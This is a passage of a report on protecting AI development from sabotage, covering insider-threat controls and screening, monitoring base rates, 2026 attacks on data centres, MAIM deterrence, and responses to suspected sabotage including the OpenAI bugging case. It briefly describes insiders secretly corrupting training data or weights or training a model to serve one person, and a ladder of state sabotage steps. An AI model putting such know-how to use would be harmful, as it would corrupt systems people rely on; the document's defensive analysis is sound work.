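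Sabotage is by definition unauthorised, so a company has to decide what even its chief executive may not authorise. The board could rule, for example, that nobody may switch off the record of changes or secretly train a model to serve one person's interests. It could also require any emergency override to have a second approval from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends having a security team with the power to resist pressure from the rest of the company, and vetting investors, who might use their financial influence to gain access.

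Junior researchers need watching as well, because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives, as Banerjee and Aarne note.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's framework for protecting model weights has five security levels, each designed to stop a corresponding class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels. The table lists the main measures that concern staff.

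| Level | Measures concerning staff |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Least privilege, records of access and basic security training |
| SL2 | Regular training, logs of all sensitive interactions with the weights and drills to find staff who don't follow the rules |
| SL3 | An insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access, tests in which experts play insiders and a way to report risks |
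| SL4 | An advanced insider threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Supervised physical access for everyone and protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

A company at SL2 should be able to stop most opportunistic hackers. But RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for that level and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. Substantial protection against insiders starts at SL3, where a main aim is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights.

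RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better software could ease the conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them. This helps less against sabotage than against theft, since someone who can't copy a model may still be able to corrupt it. Only two of the 32 experts interviewed specialised in insider threats, so RAND's list of measures against those threats shouldn't be treated as definitive.

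RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The group's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers integrity and availability as well as theft. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to what they can access. Staff at the lowest level get basic checks, while those at the highest are interviewed along with their referees. Nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the most sensitive weights, and the company would have to test and sign any code before it ran there. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network.

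Thiergart and colleagues say their system of sensitivity levels is as close to government clearance as private companies can feasibly get. They leave open whether it is good enough, or whether companies would need the government's help to vet their staff.

### What AI companies say they have done

AI companies have published little about their defences against insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's safety and security standards, and explains that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its 2025 policy on severe risks, requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, but that requirement doesn't establish that the safeguards do so.

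Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how they vet people for high-risk roles, roughly how many people have each kind of access and how they monitor that access. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether 30 or 600 people at a company can change a model's training data. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that some of this reporting goes beyond current practice. The details would go to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use them. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on staff access in October 2026, after an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI.

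### Screening before hiring

Before hiring someone, a company can check their identity, references, employment history and conflicts of interest. These checks might expose a false name or an undisclosed employer, but they can't reveal a grievance that the person develops later. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining, and that people who join with hostile intentions are less common.

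Known cases may understate how common infiltration is, because a trained infiltrator is harder to catch than an angry employee. RAND describes how states can train people and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before choosing which organisation to target. Many employers look for similar qualities, so the same agent could apply to several AI companies. An ordinary background check might well find nothing wrong.

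There is also little evidence on how well screening works. Martin and Mercer write that personnel security relies heavily on established customs, many of which are backed by only limited evidence. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, also by Martin and Mercer, adds that practitioners struggle to identify valid warning signs. Screening is still worth doing for the most sensitive jobs, but the company shouldn't relax its other controls for people who have passed.

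### Monitoring and false alarms

An organisation can use behavioural monitoring once a person has joined. Software might compare an employee's actions with her usual habits or those of her colleagues, and raise an alert if she logs in at unusual hours or changes a dataset unrelated to her project. Most people who do such things have an innocent reason.

Suppose again that three of a company's 3,000 staff are saboteurs. The monitoring system detects 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it produces these results:

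| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Other staff | 30.0 | 2,967.0 | 2,997 |
| All staff | 32.7 | 2,967.3 | 3,000 |

The system flags about 33 people, of whom about three are saboteurs. Each flagged person therefore has only about an 8% chance of being a saboteur, even though the system sounds very accurate. For half of the flagged people to be saboteurs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. If the company had no saboteurs, the system would still flag 30 people.

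Repeating the test puts more innocent staff under suspicion. If the company ran it every month and the false alarms were independent, about 11% of innocent staff, more than 340 people, would be flagged at least once in a year. The 90% detection rate is also optimistic when nobody knows the saboteur's aim, because the company has to guess which behaviour is suspicious.

An alert should therefore start an inquiry, not a sanction. The investigator can find out whether the employee's assignment explains what she did, then ask someone to inspect the change she made. A second test as accurate as the first would leave about 2.4 saboteurs and 0.3 innocent people under suspicion, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Two tests of behaviour would probably share some mistakes, since both may flag an engineer who works nights on an unusual project. Inspecting the change is a better second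 test because it doesn't depend on the engineer's habits.

Thiergart and colleagues would allow the company to suspend an employee's access when signs of risk appear. This can be reasonable even if the employee is probably innocent. If a saboteur could do $10 million of damage, an 8% chance of guilt means an expected loss of about $830,000, which is far more than a few days' work is worth. But about 30 of the 33 people suspended would have done nothing wrong. The suspension should therefore be brief and paid, cover only the sensitive systems and have no effect on the person's career.

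### Privacy, nationality and research speed

Some organisations combine computer logs with personnel records to detect grievances. The NIST guidance quoted by Thiergart and colleagues describes personnel records as especially important, because conflicts with colleagues and continuing disgruntlement often precede some kinds of insider crime. It also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers. Employees may also stop complaining if they think a complaint will raise their risk score, and the organisation would then learn less about its problems. Monitoring assets more than people can avoid some of these problems. For example, a record of every change to a dataset is useful whoever made the change, and keeping it doesn't require reading anyone's private messages.

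Rival governments can put pressure on staff from their countries by threatening relatives at home, so companies may be tempted to watch those staff more closely. RAND cites reports that China has intimidated exiles around the world and an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make them spy.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is a saboteur. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of an organisation's 3,000 staff come from a rival country and that each is three times as likely as a colleague to be a saboteur. If there are three saboteurs, the expected number among the 600 is about 1.3, so nearly 99.8% of that group are innocent. More than half of the saboteurs would be among the other staff. RAND's examples of insiders include two Americans, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen. Montes spied for Cuba after recruiters exploited her opposition to US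 policy, and Hanssen said he spied for money. Closer checks on foreigners would have missed both. It is fairer, and probably safer, to set the level of checks by what people can access and to offer help to anyone whose family is under threat.

Security also slows research. Banerjee and Aarne say many of the measures they recommend reduce productivity so much that companies hesitate to adopt them. For example, they suggest dividing work on data filters among separate teams so that few insiders understand the whole process. They concede that this could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few who do. RAND's experts disagreed most about advanced measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

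An organisation can prepare strict controls before it needs them. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to implement its full set of measures within six months of deciding to. This would spare researchers some of the burden for now, but it relies on the company recognising the danger at least six months in advance. A less burdensome option is to let researchers experiment freely on copies and apply strict controls only when their work enters a model that the company intends to use.

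### Grievances and the critical path

An organisation might prevent some sabotage by dealing with employees' problems earlier. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out a "critical path" to insider attacks in 2015. It begins with personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules. Stresses such as debt, a divorce or a missed promotion add to these. The person then starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation either ignores the behaviour or responds in a way that makes the person angrier. The risk of an attack rises as these factors accumulate.

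An organisation has the most direct control over its own response. ByteDance suspected a grievance over resources, and any laboratory where researchers compete for computing time would benefit from a fair way to appeal decisions about how resources are allocated. A manager who has to dismiss someone can explain the decision, treat the person with respect and remove their access the same day.

The evidence for the model comes mainly from studies of people known to have done harm. One study, by the US Secret Service and the CERT programme, found that a negative event at work had triggered most of the insider sabotage it examined. But studies of offenders can't show how many people with similar grievances do no harm. If 300 of the 3,000 staff had a serious dispute with a manager and all three saboteurs were among them, 99% of the aggrieved staff would still be harmless. Organisations therefore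 have good reason to settle such disputes, but a dispute alone is weak grounds for suspecting someone.

These studies also don't establish that settling disputes prevents sabotage. Researchers would have to compare similar organisations that handled grievances differently, and they would need a great many because sabotage is so rare. Fair treatment is also unlikely to deter a foreign agent. It may still help the company catch him, even if it doesn't know his motive, because colleagues who trust the company are probably more willing to report that something seems wrong.

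### Whistleblowing is not sabotage

A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it, such as a board member, a regulator or, in some cases, a journalist. A saboteur may have the same motive but damages the system instead. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous is a whistleblower if she gives the board her test results. If the board ignores her and she secretly deletes the checkpoint, she has committed sabotage, even if she was right about the danger. Openly refusing to work on the model or to approve its release is neither whistleblowing nor sabotage.

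Monitoring software can easily mistake a whistleblower for a saboteur, because she may also open files outside her usual work and copy some as evidence. She might be one of the 30 innocent people the system flags. An executive who wanted to silence her could use the alert as an excuse to suspend her access. The company should have someone independent of her managers review such alerts, and should keep confidential staff reports out of the monitoring system.

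Staff also need a way to report their own superiors. An executive who wants to corrupt a model will probably need help from engineers, and one of them may object. If the only reporting channel leads back to that executive, the engineer has little reason to use it. With a channel to independent board members or an outside body, the engineer can report the plan before anyone carries it out.

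## How can data centres be protected, and can states be deterred from attacking them?

Passwords, reviewers and background checks cannot stop someone from flying a drone into a data centre or blowing up the substation that powers it. In 2026, states struck data centres in two wars. There were also smaller attacks, some still only alleged, on power equipment in Berlin and Arizona and on the home of an AI company's chief executive.

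### Strikes on data centres in two wars

Iran first hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, the day after the US and Israel began attacking Iran. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck one of its sites and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, and their water did further damage. More than six months later, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored five services at each site.

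The attacks continued after March. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole cloud region offline, and Iran struck an Amazon site there again on 21 July. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counts at least five data centres in the Gulf that Iran or the US had attacked by August, including one of Iran's.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the March strikes, citing Amazon's support for the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). This motive is plausible, since Amazon holds part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. But Iran was also attacking refineries and tourist sites to hurt its neighbours' economies. If Iran mainly wanted to stop military computing, Amazon might protect a site by keeping military work out of it and letting others verify this, but that wouldn't help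 if Iran wanted to scare off investors. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned the region's governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions", according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). This suggests scaring investors is at least part of the aim.

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, a Russian technology company, came closer to AI development. On the night of 7 October, drones started a fire at a data centre in Sasovo that reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Yandex shut the site down, and drones hit two more of its data centres within days. It isn't clear whether the fire damaged the supercomputers. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr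 Zelensky, called the strikes a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026). The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh reports that Ukraine later targeted a data and AI centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and a site serving the social network VKontakte (*Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*).

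### Arson, a bomb and an attack on a home

On 3 January, arsonists burned cables connected to a power station in south-west Berlin, cutting off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Most had no power until 7 January. An anarchist organisation called the Volcano Group said in an online statement that it had attacked the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but when the article appeared, police had never identified or arrested a member of the group. The attackers' motive is therefore clearer than their identity. The attack also shows how indirectly such people may strike at AI, since most of those who lost power had nothing to do with it.

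In Mesa, Arizona, prosecutors accuse Xander McLendon, 23, of entering a fenced substation on 21 June and trying to put a home-made bomb on a circuit breaker. The explosion and fire did $148,000 of damage to the substation, which powers a nearby data centre, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. McLendon suffered severe burns and called the emergency services himself, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges*. A grand jury has indicted him, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. Prosecutors don't appear to have stated a motive, so it isn't yet known whether the alleged attack was connected to the data centre.

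On 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It briefly set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters the same morning. They allege that he smashed the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson.

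Moreno-Gama's motive is uncertain. He allegedly carried a document warning that AI would bring about humanity's "impending extinction", but his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. Police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

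People with much less protection than Altman are also at risk of attack. Earlier in April, someone fired 13 shots at an Indiana city councilmember's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*.

### What each defence can stop

AP notes that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are designed to keep out intruders, not missiles. They also protect only Amazon's own land. The substation in Mesa belongs to an electricity company and the cables in Berlin belong to the city's grid, so a data centre's guards could have done little about either attack.

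| Defence | Designed against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, cameras | Intruders | Drones, missiles and attacks outside the fence |
| Generators, second power line, duplicate cooling | Failure of one line or machine | An attacker who hits both, or a fire that makes it unsafe to run either |
| Spare transformers | A long wait for replacements | Repeated attacks |
| Jamming and nets | Small drones | Missiles, and drones that steer without outside signals |
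| Interceptors | Drones and missiles | Large numbers arriving together |
| Burial | Blast and fragments | Power, cooling and data lines that must reach the surface |
| Dispersal | Losing everything in one strike | More sites to guard |
| Copies in another region | Losing data | Doesn't replace lost computing power |

An operator with a spare transformer can recover from an attack far sooner, because a large new one can take years to arrive. In 2013, attackers with rifles disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and did about $15 million of damage. The power company avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity, but the repairs took nearly a month. Nobody has publicly established who fired the shots or why.

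Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that jamming and nets are among the cheaper protections against drones, while missile-defence systems and underground buildings are among the more expensive. Even a good interceptor system can let a drone through if enough arrive. If a system has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, and 20 arrive, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the system has a 99% chance of stopping each drone, the figure is still about 18%. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE during the war, according to Hindustan Times, though only a few of them hit data centres.

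The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Hindustan Times reports an estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the single site would hold at least $250 billion worth of buildings and equipment. If the UAE divided the campus into ten equal sites, one successful strike would destroy at most a tenth of it.

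Dispersal is less useful against an attacker who can strike every site. Suppose a project has ten sites and needs five to continue, so the attacker must disable six. If each strike independently has a 40% chance of success, striking all ten sites stops the project about 17% of the time, compared with 40% if it had a single site. If the chance is 70% per strike, the attacker succeeds about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a single site. The attacker needs ten strikes instead of one, but a company that spreads its chips over ten poorly defended sites may still be easier to stop than if it had kept them at one.

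### Why separate zones failed together

Amazon's separate availability zones (AZs) protect against a fire or flood, but an attacker can hit several and come back later for the rest. Amazon acknowledged that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Surviving zones may also lack the capacity to take over the work of the lost ones.

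The tools for rescuing data can fail along with the data centre. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers' workloads in Bahrain could no longer move to another region, or even make or restore backups. Amazon had advised customers to move after the March attack, and Reuters reports that most did so before the second Bahrain zone failed in April. A company training a model in a region at risk should decide beforehand to leave as soon as there is a strike nearby.

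A company can copy a model's weights out of a data centre quickly. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry one terabyte, enough for 500 billion weights, in about 13 minutes. A full checkpoint might take an hour or two. The chips would stay behind, so the company would keep its work but might have nowhere to continue it.

A company also has to be able to reach its distant copy and be legally allowed to make it. Alexander Savitsky, a Russian entrepreneur, couldn't reach the backup database for his dating app after the strikes on Yandex, because he had kept it in Yandex's own cloud. The UAE generally has strict rules about keeping data in the country, and had to let some organisations move their data abroad after the attacks. A company would do better to get such permission before a war starts.

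### Denial and punishment

Defenders can also try to deter attacks. Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will probably fail or achieve little. A spare transformer or a distant backup helps with this, but only if the attacker knows it exists. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate.

Let *G* be what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, *p* its probability of success and *C* what it costs him to carry out. Let *a* be the probability that the victim identifies him, *r* the probability that it then retaliates, and *L* the loss he would suffer. He has a reason to attack if

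*pG* > *C* + *arL*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *G* is 100, *p* is 0.5, *C* is 10, *r* is 0.5 and *L* is 200. If the victim has a 90% chance of identifying the attacker, the attack has an expected gain of 50 and an expected cost of 100, so he is better off not attacking. If he hires local arsonists and the chance of identification falls to 20%, the expected cost falls to 30 and the attack becomes worthwhile. The victim could still deter him without improving that 20% chance, by halving the attack's chance of success, which would reduce the expected gain to 25.

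Punishment also depends on *L*, the loss as the attacker sees it. A government that cares most about staying in power may not mind losing a data centre. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker values could easily threaten the wrong thing. False accusations weaken the threat too, because a state that expects its rival to blame it anyway has less to gain from restraint.

Attribution was easy in this year's wars because Iran and Ukraine announced what they had done. Punishment was also quick, with the US striking an Iranian data centre and Ukraine answering Russian strikes with its own. Yet Iran was still threatening technology companies in October. The threat of punishment might deter states much more in peacetime, since states already at war have little to fear from one more strike.

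### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most ambitious proposal for deterrence in AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, a rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because the state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and everyone might die if it lost control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation between the major AI powers, and they want those powers to make it more stable.

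The sabotage could go through several steps, each more severe than the last:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the data or weights, or make training go subtly wrong.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles, drones or agents destroy data centres.
5. The conflict widens to threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

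Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. To keep a crisis from escalating, they want states to tell one another in advance what steps they would take, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections or other methods to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI.

The proposal assumes that leaders believe superintelligence is possible and would be decisive. It also assumes that rivals can detect a dangerous project early, reach it, and set it back for long enough to matter, and that the state whose project they attack would rather stop or negotiate than go to war.

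At its best, MAIM would restrain states that don't trust each other and have signed no treaty. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race, and any delay gives it time to negotiate. If deterrence failed, the first losses might be a training run or some cooling equipment, whereas a failure of nuclear deterrence could destroy cities. The strikes of 2026 support part of the argument by showing that states will attack data centres and that cheap drones can put one out of action for months. But Iran and Ukraine were fighting wars, not trying to stop a rival's AI from becoming too powerful, so the strikes are poor evidence that a state would attack for that reason in peacetime.

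### What the critics doubt

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because red lines, the limits a state must not cross, are harder to define for AI, which improves gradually, than for an unmistakable nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. But companies hand this research over to AI bit by bit, and it isn't obvious whether a rival should act when AI does half of it or nearly all of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that deterrence can work without perfectly sharp red lines, and that states can clarify them by talking to each other. That seems right, but if a line is vague, a state may still think it has stayed on the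 safe side when its rival thinks otherwise.

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see who has crossed it. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what runs inside it. Jason Ross Arnold warns of both missed breakthroughs and false alarms in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose a rival project has a 5% chance of crossing the line in a given year, and spies detect 80% of crossings but raise false alarms in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would then be true (0.04 out of 0.135), so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that had not crossed the line.

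Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI companies struggle to keep secrets and that rival intelligence services can learn a great deal about them. This is plausible, because AI companies have weak defences against insiders. But then MAIM depends on those defences staying weak, at least against foreign spies.

Dispersal causes a similar difficulty. A state that spreads its chips over many sites and keeps copies of its weights abroad may be able to resume training elsewhere after losing a data centre. The measures that protect a company from an arsonist would therefore make MAIM less reliable. Missile defence posed the same problem for nuclear deterrence, and in 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit it so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. AI companies seem unlikely to agree to leave their data centres exposed, especially after the strikes in the Gulf. The second step on the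 list partly solves this, because corrupting the training code or data can damage the work at every site at once.

Escalation is perhaps the most serious objection. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticise the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a country that hasn't attacked anyone. A state that fears falling behind has a reason to strike early, before its rival can harden or hide the project. The rival may interpret a cyberattack on a power plant as the start of a war. Starting with the mildest steps and keeping data centres away from cities would reduce this danger, but only if both sides agree about which steps are mild. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that a state forced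 to watch its rival build something it believes could destroy it might take desperate measures with or without a doctrine.

Covert sabotage creates a further problem for deterrence. Such sabotage works best if the victim blames bad luck, but a government that thinks its training run failed by accident has not received a threat and will probably try again. A government that expects sabotage may instead mistake a software bug or damage done by an angry employee for a foreign attack, and retaliate against a state that did nothing.

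## What should be done when sabotage is suspected?

A company can mistake a software bug for an attack, and may then blame an innocent employee. It can also restart a failed training run without noticing that somebody sabotaged it. At first, it should keep both explanations open and take steps that make sense under either.

### How much a suspicious sign proves

Suppose that one in 1,000 failed training runs was sabotaged, and that unexplained edits to the training code appear in 30% of sabotaged runs and 0.5% of other failed runs. Engineers investigating a failure find such an edit. Out of 100,000 failed runs, 100 would be sabotaged, and 30 of those would contain an unexplained edit. About 500 of the other 99,900 would contain one too. The probability that the run was sabotaged is therefore 30 out of 530, or about 6%.

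A 6% chance that an edit was sabotage is enough to justify preserving evidence. If copying the logs and files costs $2,000, and having them would be worth $1 million in a real case of sabotage, copying them is worth the money at any probability above 0.2%. But 6% is far too low to justify accusing anyone, because a company that accused someone whenever it found such an edit would be wrong about 94% of the time.

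The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody really knows. The same edit would raise the probability of sabotage to about 38% if one failed run in 100 were sabotage, but to only about 0.6% if one in 10,000 were. Finding no edit is weak evidence against sabotage, since it lowers the probability only from 0.1% to 0.07%.

Suppose the log entries for the edit are also missing, and that this is 20 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. This second sign raises the probability of sabotage to about 55%, but only if it is independent of the first. The two may not be independent, because a faulty maintenance script could have both changed the code and deleted the entries.

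Engineers can repeat part of the training run from the same checkpoint on different machines. If the fault disappears, the original hardware probably caused it. If it returns, the cause is more likely to be in the code or data, though it could still be an honest mistake. At this stage, a colleague's known grievance is only weak evidence that anyone acted deliberately, because most people with grievances do no harm.

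### Preserving the evidence

Engineers usually want to fix a failed run and restart it, which can destroy evidence. Restarting a machine clears its memory, a new run may overwrite old checkpoints, and many systems delete their logs after a few weeks. The company should first copy whatever will disappear soonest, such as memory contents and the list of running programs. It can then copy the logs, code, data, settings and checkpoints, as well as door records and camera footage. Recording a hash of each copy lets investigators show later that nobody has altered it.

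Someone outside the affected team should copy the files needed for the investigation and keep the copies where the team's administrators can't change them. If the rumours about ByteDance were true, the culprit sat in the meetings about the problem and would have heard any plans discussed there for investigating it. The company needs the same files whatever the saboteur's motive.

### Containing the damage quietly

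The company then has to stop the damage from spreading, for instance by holding back a new model and setting aside a suspect dataset. If it cut off one employee's access, he would learn that he is under suspicion. If he is guilty, he might then delete evidence, trigger further sabotage he had prepared, or leave the country.

Measures that apply to everyone are less likely to alert the suspect. The company could change every password on the training cluster, delay all code changes for a week and make the backups read-only. It could also let the suspect keep working but send his changes to a separate copy of the project, so that they never reach the real model. If it can't make his actions harmless, it should remove his access at once, even if it loses evidence.

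Motive matters more once sabotage is suspected. A rival's agent may have accomplices and a second way in, whereas an angry employee may do damage as soon as someone confronts him. A company that doesn't know which it faces should protect its backups first, because that is quick and works against both.

### The listening device at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI had to respond to a hidden audio recorder before it knew the motive, although the case is one of alleged espionage, not sabotage. On 30 September, its staff found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it around 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.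 OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but its circuit board cost $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. The company recovered no files from the memory card, so it didn't know what the device had captured.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to trace the device to an employee. The room had no camera when the device was installed. But cameras elsewhere had shown Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on the product team, near the room almost a dozen times in September, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). He was not authorized to use the room, but walking past it is weak evidence that he planted the device.

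OpenAI then installed what ABC News describes as a hidden camera in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Security staff found a second, similar device later that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The bag also held his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

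The footage is much stronger evidence than his walks past the room, because few people other than whoever planted the device had a reason to look in that spot. If OpenAI had confronted him on 30 September, it would have had neither the footage nor the second device. But waiting was risky. OpenAI says it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Watching a suspected saboteur for five days might have led to far more harm if that person could change a model's training data.

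OpenAI didn't need to know what the recordings were for to take any of these steps. The criminal complaint accuses Alfozan only of intercepting oral communications. It doesn't say what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, and it doesn't establish that anyone received them or that the Saudi government was involved. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was less cautious when the court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, and spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats".

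### The dispute over his motive

Prosecutors said on 18 October that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he had replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). They didn't say in their filing that this person told him to plant the device, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, which cites CNBC. They left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, and argued that his conduct was criminal whatever his motive, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

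The next day Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail because he might flee. His lawyers replied that he had booked the flight in advance and had a US citizenship interview on 6 November. Prosecutors had also pointed out that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country. The defence says the official is the wife's brother-in-law, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Alfozan's Saudi contacts therefore mattered to the court before anyone had shown why he allegedly made the recordings. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

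Later that month, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Within days, on 23 November, they told the court that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also alleged that he had photographed the confidential terms of a deal with another company. In earlier filings, they had accused him of using OpenAI's Codex tool to look for details of its meetings with Saudi officials. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, adds that his lawyers portray him as an overly curious tinkerer who meant no harm.

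At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Tse nevertheless ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor, and Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that he may not contact OpenAI's employees. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". Prosecutors say nobody should assume that their investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

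*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay. At the start of December 2026, two months after OpenAI found the device, the allegations were therefore still unproven and the motive in dispute.

### Finding how far the damage goes

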